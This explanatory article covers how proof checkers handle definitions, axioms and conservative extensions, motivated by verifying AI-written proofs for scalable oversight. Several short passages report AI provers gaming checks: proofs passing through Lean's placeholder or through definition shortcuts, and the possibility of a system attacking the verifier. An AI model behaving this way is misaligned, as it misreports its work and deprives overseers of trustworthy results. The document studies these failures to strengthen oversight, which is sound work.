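# Verifying AI-generated proofs and programs that use concepts the checker does not contain

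## Formal proofs, proof checkers and concepts the checker lacks

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof checker, can decide whether every step is correct. Mathematicians use formal proofs to prove theorems, and engineers use them to show that software does what it should. AI systems now write many formal proofs, and these may use definitions, axioms or ways of reasoning that the checker does not contain. This raises a question older than AI: when does such a proof still establish its conclusion for someone who accepts only what the checker contains?

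### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal language is a fixed stock of symbols with a grammar strict enough that a program can tell a sentence from a string of junk. A theory is a formal language plus axioms, which are sentences one may write down without argument, plus rules of inference, which license a new sentence on the strength of earlier ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The last line is a theorem. (Textbooks differ a little here. Simpson (2006), in *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, holds the logical rules fixed, so that a language and some axioms are enough to specify a formal system.)

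Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has variables for numbers, the symbols 0, 1, +, ·, < and =, and the logical terms "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". Eight of its axioms state basic facts, such as m + 0 = m. The rest are induction axioms, one for each property that the language can express. The axiom for a property states that if 0 has it, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but they share a pattern that a program can recognise.

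Here is a complete proof in PA:

1. For all m and n, m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1.
2. (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) = ((1 + 1) + 1) + 1.

A checker is a program that decides whether a text is a valid proof in a fixed theory. It parses line 1 and finds it in the list of axioms. Line 2 is not an axiom, so the checker tries the rules. One rule allows each variable in a "for all" sentence to be replaced with a particular term. Replacing m with 1 + 1 and n with 1 turns line 1 into exactly line 2, so the checker accepts. Its decision does not depend on what addition is or who wrote the lines.

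Line 2 means 2 + 2 = 4, but PA has no symbols 2 or 4, which are abbreviations to help the reader. If the prover had submitted "2 + 2 = 4", a strict PA checker would have rejected it at the first character, even though the sentence is true and the argument for it is correct.

For serious work, people use a proof assistant, a large program in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are well-known examples. Every proof must pass the kernel, a small part of the program. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), by Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, explains that faults in the automation around the kernel do no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the automation produces. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the account of a large mathematical collaboration, describes the kernel's job as checking a tree of deductions against the theorems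 it has already accepted. The main danger is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel certify the proposition False, from which every statement follows. Developers therefore try to keep kernels small enough to audit. The kernel is usually only part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it claims.

### Programs and their specifications

Verifying a program means proving a theorem that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. The specification often consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For a sorting program, the precondition might be that the input is a finite list of numbers, and the postcondition that the output is in ascending order and has exactly the same entries as the input. The requirement about the entries is easy to forget, but without it, a program that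 always returns the empty list meets the specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does.

Proofs of this sort are long. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives figures for two famous cases. The seL4 operating system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs that the code matches its specification take around 165,000 lines of Isabelle. CompCert, a verified compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines that define what the programming languages mean, and 32,000 lines of proof. When the seL4 team added one feature, re-verification took around a person-year. People would like to automate this work because it takes so much effort.

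### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise the work of a more capable AI system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats it as the training problem of giving accurate feedback on tasks too complex for people to check directly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, treat it as a problem about proofs, in which a weak verifier has to check the output of a powerful prover that may be dishonest. Formal proof looks ideal for this because finding a proof can be very hard but checking it is mechanical, and an invalid proof fails whatever its author intended. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a 2026 post that argues for building oversight on formal methods, lists this independence from the model as one of the approach's main advantages. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026),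 in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, make the same point about proofs from unsupervised runs, where one has to trust the checker but can ignore the model's reasoning. The post also acknowledges that someone has to write the specification, which is hard even for experts, and that a capable enough system might attack the verifier itself.

The proof and the checker must also share a theory. Let B be the base theory, consisting of the axioms and rules that the checker accepts, and let E be an extended theory that adds new symbols, axioms or rules to B. Suppose an AI system produces a valid proof in E, but the checker handles only B. If we add E to the checker, the guarantee is only as good as E, which the untrusted AI system proposed. If we instead require a proof in B, there may be none, or the shortest may be too long to store. The problem is to determine when a proof in E justifies its conclusion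 for someone who trusts only B, how much work it takes to make use of that justification, and which errors still get through. Logicians have answered a good part of this, but research on scalable oversight seems hardly to have asked it in these terms. Applying the logical results to AI provers therefore often requires an inference that no published source has made.

### Numbers and sets of numbers

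For example, let B be PA and let E be ACA0, which adds sets. The language of ACA0 has a second sort of variable, X, Y, Z, for sets of numbers, and a symbol ∈ for membership. ACA stands for "arithmetical comprehension axiom", the axiom that for any condition on n that quantifies only over numbers, there is a set containing exactly the numbers that meet it. The 0 means that induction is restricted. PA has an induction axiom for every property, while ACA0 has a single induction axiom about sets: any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number.

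This modest addition is enough to prove theorems about real numbers. A set of numbers can encode an infinite sequence of fractions, and so a real number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* lists among the theorems of ACA0 that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a least upper bound, a fact that no sentence of PA expresses.

One can use a set to prove a plain arithmetic theorem in ACA0, for example that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor.

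- Let X be the set of all n such that every k with 1 < k ≤ n has a prime divisor. The condition quantifies only over numbers, so comprehension supplies X.
- 0 is in X, since no k satisfies 1 < k ≤ 0.
- Suppose n is in X. For n + 1 the only new case is k = n + 1. If that number is 1 there is nothing to show, and if it is prime it divides itself. Otherwise it equals a · b with a and b both greater than 1, so a is at most n. Since n is in X, a has a prime divisor, which also divides n + 1.
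- So n + 1 is in X, and by the induction axiom X contains every number.

A PA checker rejects this proof at the first mention of X. The proof is easy to repair by replacing each "n ∈ X" with the condition that defines X, and replacing the induction axiom for sets with PA's own induction axiom for that condition.

Some proofs cannot be handled by swapping one set for one condition. The finite form of Ramsey's theorem, in its simplest case, states that for every m there is an N such that, however one colours the pairs of numbers below N red or blue, some m of those numbers have all their pairs in one colour. PA's language can express this because a single number can encode a finite colouring. A well-known proof uses infinite colourings. Suppose some m has no such N. Then every N has a bad colouring, one in which no m numbers have all their pairs in one colour, and these colourings form an infinite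 tree with finitely many branches at each node. König's lemma gives an infinite path through the tree, which amounts to a bad colouring of all pairs of numbers. But the infinite form of Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite set of numbers with all their pairs in one colour, and any m of its members contradict the claim that the colouring is bad. ACA0 proves both König's lemma and this infinite form of Ramsey's theorem. However, these are statements about all trees and all colourings, so they quantify over sets, and swapping one set for one condition is not enough to remove them. Simpson proves the nontrivial result that every arithmetic sentence provable in ACA0 is nevertheless provable in PA.

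### Four ways to exceed a checker

The mildest way to go beyond the checker's concepts is to introduce a new name for something its language can already express. The numeral 2 and the word "prime" are examples. Simpson writes "n is prime" as n > 1 and, for all m and k, if n = m · k then m = 1 or k = 1. Anyone can replace the word with this formula.

Some new symbols are introduced by axioms alone, without a definition. No formula of PA defines the ∈ of ACA0, so for a checker its meaning comes entirely from the comprehension and induction axioms. We then need to know whether those axioms prove any statements about numbers that PA cannot. An extension that proves none is called conservative over PA.

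A proof may also rely on a stronger axiom without using new vocabulary. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), about a conjecture on finite fields, comes with a Lean proof that takes two results from the literature as axioms. A reader of the formal proof has to trust both those results and their formal wording. In the crudest case, the prover assumes what it was supposed to prove. Lean has a placeholder that allows this, meant for unfinished work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs in one test setting because they relied on the placeholder.

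Finally, a proof may need a new rule of inference. The Morgan-Mullen proof uses 25 small programs, run outside Lean's kernel, for its large finite computations, and relies on a program's result when it returns "true". Lean lists the permission to do this among its axioms, but it works as a rule for inferring a sentence from a program's output. The trusted base therefore grows to include Lean's compiler, its interpreter and the library code that the programs call.

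*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) concerns the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all "powerful", meaning divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. The project checked 3,524 computed certificates in Lean's kernel itself, and its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This took more computing time than the free allowance of the project's automatic testing service could cover.

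### In the proof or in the statement

Where a concept occurs matters just as much. In the argument about prime divisors, the set X occurs only inside the proof, so readers don't need it to understand what the theorem asserts, but "prime" occurs in the theorem itself. Suppose the prover's definition of "prime" omits the condition n > 1. Then 1 counts as prime and divides everything, so "every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor" becomes trivial, yet the proof is valid and the kernel accepts it.

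*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), on Lean proofs in system identification, points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements. The kernel also doesn't check whether the hypotheses are appropriate. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes that a theorem can pass even if it assumes more than its source did.

Whether readers must trust a definition can depend on the theorem being proved. Avigad and colleagues verified part of a system that certifies, on a blockchain, that a program for a virtual machine called Cairo ran to completion. Their Lean code defines what counts as one step of that machine. If the goal is to show that the system respects Cairo's rules, readers must trust this definition, because it is part of the theorem. In earlier work, the team had proved that particular Cairo programs meet higher-level specifications.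 Combining the two results gives a conclusion that does not contain the definition, which becomes "only a stepping stone", in their phrase. It then no longer matters whether the definition matches anyone's idea of Cairo.

Lean can list the axioms on which a theorem depends, which exposes a stronger axiom but not a bad definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a 2026 research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. To guard against such errors, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which assumes that AI agents write all the code and proofs and may game their objective, admits a specification to the trusted base only after a human has reviewed it. Famous results need this kind of review too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a version of the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Gusev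 and Bernal Neira report that its agents took 88 hours to find the proof and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. Later that month independent review was still incomplete, and the remaining work included comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

Avigad and colleagues place the strength of Lean's own theory just slightly above that of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual official foundation of mathematics. Both PA and ACA0 are much weaker. An AI system that writes proofs in Lean will therefore seldom need an axiom that Lean lacks, though it may add one to save labour, as in the Morgan-Mullen case. In practice, most missing concepts are probably missing definitions, because the kernel has rules for making definitions but contains very few of its own. The rest come from a library outside the kernel, and the prover must define whatever the library lacks.

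## Definitions that can be replaced by what they abbreviate

A prover takes the least risk when it adds only names for things that the checker's theory can already express, as "prime" does for PA. Logicians have two tests for whether a definition does no more than this. The philosopher Patrick Suppes sets them out in a handbook article, *Definition II* (1991):

- Eliminability: for every sentence that contains the new symbol, there is a sentence without it that B and the definition together prove equivalent.
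- Non-creativity: B and the definition together prove no sentence without the new symbol that B could not prove alone.

Suppes credits both tests to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions describes that attribution as mistaken folklore. The entry calls the second test "conservativeness". An extension is definitional if every symbol it adds has a definition that passes both tests.

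The circular definition "R(x) if and only if R(x)" lets us prove nothing new, but it gives no way to eliminate R, so it fails the first test. Suppes's example of a creative definition starts from a theory with one operation, ∘, and one axiom, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). It then adds a constant e, "defined" by the equation x ∘ e = x. This causes no contradiction, but it lets us prove that there is a y such that x ∘ y = x for every x. The original theory cannot prove this, because its axiom also holds for addition on the positive integers, where there is no such y. A definition can therefore add an assumption without causing an inconsistency that would reveal it.

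### Three forms that always work

The usual way to pass both tests is to write the definition in one of three standard forms:

- A predicate: H(x) if and only if φ(x).
- A constant: a = y if and only if ψ(y), together with a proof in B that exactly one y satisfies ψ.
- A function: f(x) = y if and only if χ(x, y), together with a proof in B that for every x exactly one y satisfies χ.

Predicates and functions may have several arguments. The right-hand side may use only symbols of B and previously defined symbols, and every free variable in it must also appear on the left. The last condition is easy to overlook, but breaking it can cause a contradiction, as in Suppes's example "R(x) if and only if x + y = 0". Setting both x and y to 0 makes R(0) true, while setting x to 0 and y to 1 makes R(0) false, because 0 + 1 is not 0.

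The whole-number square root is an example of a function defined this way: r(n) = y if and only if y · y ≤ n and n < (y + 1) · (y + 1). Thus r(10) = 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. PA has to prove that exactly one such y exists for every n.

- Existence, by induction: for n = 0, y = 0 works. Suppose y works for n. Then y also works for n + 1, unless n + 1 = (y + 1) · (y + 1), in which case y + 1 works.
- Uniqueness: suppose y and z both work for n, and y < z. Then y + 1 ≤ z, so n < (y + 1) · (y + 1) ≤ z · z ≤ n, which is impossible.

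The sentence "for every n, r(n) ≤ n", which uses the new symbol, translates into PA as "for every n there is a y such that y · y ≤ n, n < (y + 1) · (y + 1), and y ≤ n". The symbol ≤ is itself an abbreviation, so a strict translator also replaces each "a ≤ b" with "a < b or a = b".

A proof that uses r must also be translated, and the translation relies on the proofs of existence and uniqueness above. If the proof goes from "every number has property P" to "r(n) has property P", the translated step needs existence, because some y must meet the condition for r(n). A step from "r(n) is even and r(n) > 5" to "some number is even and greater than 5" needs uniqueness, because otherwise the two halves of the translated premise could be about different numbers. Induction requires no additional proof, since an induction axiom for a condition that mentions r becomes PA's induction axiom for the translated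 condition.

Suppose the prover forgets the upper bound and writes "r(n) = y if and only if y · y ≤ n". Existence is still easy to prove, because 0 always works, but uniqueness fails at n = 1. Since 0 · 0 ≤ 1, r(1) = 0, and since 1 · 1 ≤ 1, r(1) = 1. So 0 = 1, which PA refutes. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepted this definition would accept a proof of any sentence.

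A definition can also fail because nothing satisfies it. Suppes defines subtraction by "x − y = z if and only if x = y + z", and uses this to turn "if y ≠ 0 then x − y ≠ x" into "if y ≠ 0 then x ≠ y + x". The definition works for the integers, but Peano arithmetic has no negative numbers. There it gives 0 = 1 + (0 − 1), which contradicts the theorem that 1 plus any number is not 0. Whether a definition is legitimate therefore depends on the theory it is added to, so one checker may correctly accept a definition that another correctly rejects.

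A common repair is to stipulate a value for the cases nobody cares about, for instance that x − y is 0 whenever x < y. The definition then passes both tests, but people have to take care when reading sentences that use it, because 3 − 5 = 0 is now a theorem.

Some good definitions don't look like any of the three forms. We usually define powers by two equations, m^0 = 1 and m^(n + 1) = m^n · m, and the second has the new symbol on both sides. The Stanford entry points out that PA proves this definition equivalent to one in standard form. A single number can encode a finite list, so the standard form can say that m^n = y exactly when some list starts with 1, has each later entry equal to m times the one before, and has y as entry number n (counting from 0).

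### Names that rest on existence alone

Mathematicians often name an object without knowing or caring whether it is unique. "Let p be a prime greater than a million" introduces a witness constant. "For each n, let g(n) be a prime greater than n" introduces a Skolem function, a new function symbol that gives a witness for each input. PA proves that for every n there is a prime greater than n, so let E be PA with the added symbol g and the axiom that g(n) is a prime greater than n.

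One cannot eliminate g as one can eliminate r. Consider the sentence "g(1) = 2". We can interpret g(n) as the smallest prime above n, or as the second smallest. Both readings make the axiom true, and they agree about everything that PA's language can express. But g(1) is 2 on the first reading and 3 on the second. A PA sentence has the same truth value on both, so no PA sentence is equivalent to "g(1) = 2". (This is Padoa's method, a standard way to show that a symbol has no definition in terms of the others.)

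The new symbol is still non-creative. When the symbol is a witness constant p, we can take any proof that uses p and ends in a sentence without p, and replace p everywhere with a fresh variable. The result is an argument that the conclusion follows if some number is a prime greater than a million. PA proves that there is such a number, so PA proves the conclusion.

For a Skolem function, the usual argument uses interpretations. Suppose B does not prove some sentence C of its own language. Then there is an interpretation in which B's axioms are true and C is false. Let g return a suitable witness for each input. This makes g's axiom true without changing anything else, so C is still false and E cannot prove it. *A constructive proof of Skolem theorem for constructive logic* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a logic that doesn't assume every sentence is true or false. It adds that if the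 existence statement was an axiom, the function's axiom makes it redundant.

The conditions are that B proves the existence statement, that the symbol is new, and that the symbol doesn't appear in B's other axioms without further argument. The last condition matters for theories with infinite families of axioms, one for each formula, because a new symbol creates new formulas. These extra axioms are harmless in PA because PA can define the smallest witness. One can read g(n) as "the smallest prime greater than n" throughout, which turns every induction axiom that mentions g into one that PA already has. In set theory, however, allowing Skolem functions in the axioms that form sets can bring in a version of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once.

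This problem comes up in practice because automated provers routinely introduce Skolem functions. Proof assistants that rebuild these provers' output typically use the axiom of choice to imitate the functions. In *No Choice*, Färber and Kaliszyk give a method for rebuilding the proofs without Skolem functions, so that systems whose logic lacks choice can use the proofs too.

### What removal costs

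Translating one definition is cheap, but definitions build on each other. Consider a network of two-way roads, and let T₀(x, y) mean that x and y are the same place or that a road joins them. Now define T₁, T₂ and so on up to T₄₀ by the rule

Tₙ(x, y) if and only if there is a z such that Tₙ₋₁(x, z) and Tₙ₋₁(y, z).

Tₙ(x, y) holds when one can get from x to y in at most 2ⁿ steps through some halfway point z. Each definition contains the previous one twice, so unfolding T₄₀ by plain replacement gives two copies of T₃₉, four of T₃₈, and eventually 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) copies of T₀. At one byte per copy, the formula takes up more than a terabyte.

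In nearly every theory anyone uses, definitions cannot make proofs exponentially shorter, so a checker without them is not at a hopeless disadvantage. *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic* (Avigad, 2003) proves that definitions can be eliminated from proofs in polynomial time in any classical first-order theory that proves there are at least two objects. Peano arithmetic is such a theory because it proves that 0 and 1 are different. The number of steps needed to eliminate the definitions is at most a constant times a fixed power of the original proof's length. The new proof is therefore at most polynomially longer, since a program cannot write more symbols than it takes steps.

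Both facts hold because plain replacement is only one way to remove a definition, and a wasteful one. Buss and Johnson (2010), in *The quantifier complexity of polynomial-size iterated definitions in first-order logic*, use the example of paths in a network to explain a better one. Rewrite the rule so that it contains the earlier predicate only once:

Tₙ(x, y) if and only if there is a z such that, for every u, if u = x or u = y, then Tₙ₋₁(u, z).

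This means the same as before, since u can only be x or y, but unfolding it yields one copy of Tₙ₋₁ at each level instead of two. Each level adds about 16 symbols, so T₄₀ comes to around 650 symbols.

The new formula must also be able to replace the old definition everywhere in the proof. It is enough to prove, at each level, that the version with one copy of Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to the version with two. This equivalence proof is short and the same at every level because it works without expanding Tₙ₋₁. Forty definitions therefore require forty short proofs, and no line in them needs more than a few copies of the formula from the level below.

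The general method, which Buss and Johnson trace to Ferrante and Rackoff and to unpublished work by Solovay, turns any formula that mentions a predicate several times into an equivalent one that mentions it once. If some of the mentions are under a "not", one way to do this is to let one object stand for "true" and another for "false", which is why a theory might need two objects. The result is very hard to read. In this form, T₄₀ contains 80 nested quantifiers, two for each level, alternating between "there is" and "for every". That hardly matters to a machine, but a person who wants to know what the formula means will find the forty definitions much easier to understand.

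The checker can also avoid the trillion copies by storing each formula as a diagram instead of a string of symbols. Each distinct part appears once in the diagram, and everything that uses the part points to it. The original T₄₀, with its two copies per level, then takes up about forty small entries. The checker must also record which entries it has dealt with, since a program that follows every pointer afresh still makes 2^40 visits. A shared entry is a definition without a name, and it helps only if the checker accepts proofs in this format.

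Avigad's theorem also covers Skolem functions, under the stronger condition that the theory can code finite functions. A Skolem function has infinitely many values, but any finite selection of them fits into a finite table, and a theory that can code such tables can use them in place of the function. PA meets this condition because a number can encode a list of pairs.

Much less is known about pure logic, where there are no axioms to do the coding. In *Efficient elimination of Skolem functions in LKh*, Komara (2019) describes the general question as still open and notes that the general elimination methods make proofs grow at least exponentially. He shows that the growth is only linear for a single Skolem function in logic without equality, provided that none of the proof's lemmas contain the function.

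Removing Skolem functions can lengthen a proof more when lemmas are not allowed. Baaz, Hetzl and Weller (2012) prove in *On the Complexity of Proof Deskolemization* that, given a lemma-free proof of a formula with Skolem functions in place of some quantifiers, the shortest lemma-free proof of the original formula can be exponentially longer, but no worse than that. If the functions are introduced in an optimised way, the increase can outgrow any fixed number of nested exponentials. This matters in practice because many automated provers output essentially lemma-free proofs of formulas with Skolem functions. If the checker's theory can code finite functions and its proofs may use lemmas, Avigad's polynomial bound applies instead.

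Nobody seems to have applied these results to AI provers, but the inference is short. Suppose an AI system adds only explicit definitions to PA, along with Skolem functions whose existence statements PA proves, and derives a conclusion that contains none of the new names. Then a known procedure turns its proof into a PA proof in polynomial time. Someone who trusts only PA can therefore accept the conclusion without running the procedure. They only have to check that each addition has the right form and comes with the proofs it needs. (Polynomial doesn't always mean affordable. If the bound were a cube, a proof of a million symbols could grow to 10^18.)

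### How proof assistants admit definitions

Proof assistants work in much this way. They check a definition once, when it comes in, and afterwards let proofs use the name.

The HOL family consists of proof assistants for higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects. Rob Arthan counts HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL and ProofPower among the systems that share the family's approach to definitions, which dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Definitions*, a set of notes on HOL Light, gives the basic rule. The user supplies a new name c and an expression t with no free variables, and the system returns the theorem c = t. The user doesn't have to prove existence or uniqueness separately, because t already denotes exactly one thing. To introduce a new type, the user has to show that it corresponds one-to-one to a non-empty part of an existing type.

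HOL4 also has a rule for introducing constants after proving only that suitable values exist. The manual entry for HOL's *Definition.new_specification* illustrates the rule with whole-number division. The user first proves that there are functions MOD and DIV such that, for every n > 0 and every k, k = (DIV k n) · n + MOD k n and MOD k n < n. The system then introduces constants with those names and that property. The property fixes the quotient and remainder whenever n > 0 but leaves division by 0 unspecified, so DIV is partly like r and partly like g.

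HOL implements Arthan's newer and more general version of the rule as *Definition.gen_new_specification*. The manual lists the conditions under which this function rejects a definition, and some of them are Suppes's conditions in a different form. The new names must be distinct. The witness expressions may not contain free variables, which rules out the stray y in "x + y = 0".

In logics with types, a definition must meet another condition: every type variable in it, which stands for an arbitrary type, must also appear in the type of the constant being defined. Suppose c is a truth value defined by "c = (type α has exactly one element)". This makes c true when α has one element and false when α has two, so c would be both true and false. Arthan recalls on the Isabelle mailing list that an actual unsoundness in the early HOL systems revealed the need for this condition.

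Logicians have proved that these rules are non-creative. In a mailing-list exchange with Owens, Arthan credits Andrew Pitts with proving this for the older rule using interpretations, and says that he proved the newer rule conservative in terms of what is provable. The older rule is a special case of the newer one, so Arthan's result covers both.

Isabelle/HOL lets one name have different definitions at different types, so that + can mean one thing for numbers and another for matrices. This means that checking each definition by itself is not enough. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) cites a sufficient condition due to Obua: no two definitions of the same name overlap, and unfolding definitions always ends. The second requirement excludes circular definitions, such as defining R as "not P" and P as "not R".

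In Lean, a definition consists of a name, a type and a body. The kernel checks that the body has the stated type and uses only names that are already defined. As in HOL, the body denotes one thing, so existence and uniqueness need no separate proof. When the kernel checks whether two expressions are the same, it replaces a name with its body only where the comparison requires it. This usually avoids anything like the trillion copies. Lean turns recursive definitions, such as the one for powers, into bodies that use built-in recursion principles before passing them to the kernel. To name something they have only proved to exist, users apply the axiom of choice. This is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so it appears in the list of axioms on which a theorem depends.

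Metamath has a much smaller checker, which does little more than substitute expressions for variables. It has no special rule for definitions. In Metamath's main library a definition is formally an axiom, and the checker would not reject a bad one. The library's maintainers instead rely on conventions for the form of definitions and a separate program that checks whether definitions follow them. Mario Carneiro's successor system, Metamath Zero, handles definitions in the checker itself. There, one can always replace a defined term with its definition, so adding definitions cannot make a sound system unsound.

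## Conservative extensions and what they guarantee

Suppes's test of non-creativity can also be applied to symbols without definitions, such as the ∈ of ACA0. Logicians call any extension that passes the test conservative, and they use three versions of the idea.

- E is conservative over B if B proves every sentence of its own language that E proves.
- E is conservative over B for a class of sentences in B's language if B proves every sentence in the class that E proves.
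- E is model-conservative over B if one can turn every model of B into a model of E just by giving the new symbols a meaning.

A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all its axioms true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model of PA. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

In arithmetic, the classes of sentences that matter most are Π1 and Π2. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, a checkable fact holds", where a program can check the fact for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds", as in "for every n there is a prime greater than n". Every Π1 sentence also counts as Π2, because the checkable fact can ignore m. Claims about programs often fit these forms.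 "Whenever the program halts, its output is sorted" is Π1, because a program can check it for any given input and number of steps. "The program halts on every input" is Π2.

Model-conservativity implies conservativity, by the same argument as for Skolem functions. That argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if B does not prove a sentence, B has a model in which that sentence is false.

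An extension can be conservative even if some models of the original theory cannot be expanded to satisfy the new axioms. For example, we can extend PA with a constant c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so if its conclusion doesn't mention c, replacing c with a large enough number gives a PA proof of the same conclusion. The extension is therefore conservative. But the standard model cannot be expanded to satisfy all the axioms, because no natural number is greater than every natural number.

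### ACA0 over Peano arithmetic

Simpson shows that ACA0 is conservative over PA by showing that it is model-conservative. Take any model M of PA. To get a model of ACA0, let the set variables X, Y and Z range over Def(M), the collection of all sets of M's numbers that some formula of PA's language defines. The formula may mention particular numbers in M, so for each number a in M, the set of all n greater than a is in Def(M). We then check that ACA0's axioms hold in this model.

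- The basic axioms about + and · don't mention sets, so they are still true.
- Induction: let X be a set in Def(M), and let φ be a formula that defines it. The induction axiom for X amounts to PA's induction axiom for φ, which is true in M.
- Comprehension: take a condition on n that quantifies only over numbers. It may mention sets that are already in Def(M). Replace each "t ∈ X" in it with the formula that defines X, applied to t. The result is a formula of PA's language, so the numbers that satisfy it form a set in Def(M).

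Every model of PA therefore extends to a model of ACA0, and PA proves every arithmetic sentence that ACA0 proves.

This also covers the proof of Ramsey's theorem by infinite colourings. When a lemma in that proof quantifies over sets, the quantifier ranges over all of Def(M) in the model, and we never have to express it in PA's language.

However, the argument shows that a PA proof exists without producing one. Searching through all possible PA proofs would eventually find it, but probably not within anyone's lifetime. *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009), which gives another non-constructive proof of the theorem, cites an older proof by Shoenfield that supplies an algorithm for turning any ACA0 proof of a contradiction into a PA proof of a contradiction. The same idea works for any arithmetic sentence C if a proof of C is treated as a derivation of a contradiction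 from "not C". The resulting PA proof may be far too long to write down, because no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the growth in proof length. Zach (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, credits this result to Solovay or Pudlák or both.

### Classes and infinite trees

The same construction works for set theory. All the variables of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) range over sets. Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory (NBG) adds classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets, such as the class of all sets. Its comprehension axiom provides a class for every condition that quantifies only over sets. To turn a model of ZF into a model of NBG, add the classes that formulas of ZF define. NBG is therefore conservative over ZF, a result that *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* also mentions as within reach of its own method. (Some versions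 of NBG include a single function that chooses an element from every non-empty set. For these the base theory is ZF with the axiom of choice, and the proof is harder.)

Conservativity for a class is useful when the base theory is very weak. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) has a symbol for every function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is set before they start, and it has induction only for conditions without quantifiers. WKL0 is a theory of numbers and sets, like ACA0, but its comprehension axioms provide only sets that are computable from sets already given. Its induction axioms cover conditions of the form "there is an m such that a checkable fact holds". It also includes weak König's lemma, the principle that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. This lemma does not follow from the other axioms, because Kleene constructed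 a computable infinite tree of this kind with no computable path.

WKL0 proves many standard theorems of analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Peano's theorem that certain differential equations have solutions. Yet every Π2 sentence that WKL0 proves is a theorem of PRA. The encyclopedia derives this from three results:

- Parsons showed that PA with induction restricted as in WKL0 is conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences.
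- Friedman showed that this restricted form of PA proves the same arithmetic sentences as RCA0, which is WKL0 without weak König's lemma.
- Harrington showed that adding the lemma to RCA0 yields no new arithmetic sentences, nor any new sentences of the form "every set X meets an arithmetic condition".

The guarantee stops at Π2, since WKL0's induction axioms include more complex sentences that PRA does not prove.

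*The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* (2016) extends the result. It adds the infinite form of Ramsey's theorem, for pairs and two colours, to WKL0, and proves that the combination is still conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences. This allows a stronger conclusion about the proof by infinite colourings. That proof uses the infinite Ramsey theorem for pairs and two colours, and it applies König's lemma to a tree of colourings. A colouring of the pairs below N extends to the pairs below N + 1 in at most 2^N ways, so there is a bound on the branching, and for such trees weak König's lemma is enough. The finite theorem is Π2, because a program can check for any given m and N whether every colouring works. PRA therefore proves it, although PRA cannot even mention an infinite colouring. (In this case there is independent confirmation, since a direct argument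 shows that N = 4^m is large enough.)

### Hilbert's programme

The idea that one may use doubtful concepts if they yield nothing new about trusted ones goes back to David Hilbert. In 1921 he proposed formalising all of classical mathematics, including its infinite sets, and then proving that the formal system never leads to a contradiction. The proof could use only finitary methods, which deal with concrete objects such as rows of strokes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he moved from consistency towards conservativity in the second half of the 1920s. He distinguished real propositions, which one can verify by calculation, from ideal ones, which one cannot check directly in this way. Ideal propositions were acceptable if they never led to a real proposition that was false.

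Hilbert compared this to the use of imaginary numbers in algebra. The standard formula for cubic equations uses the square root of −121 to find the solution x = 4 to x³ = 15x + 4. Anyone who doubts that −121 has a square root can still check that 4³ = 15 · 4 + 4.

If E is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, every Π1 sentence it proves is true, whatever one thinks of its other axioms. Suppose E proved a false Π1 sentence, "for all n, P(n)". Then P would fail for some particular number, and E could prove this by carrying out the calculation, so E would contradict itself. It is difficult to know that E is consistent, however, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the kind of proof Hilbert had hoped for.

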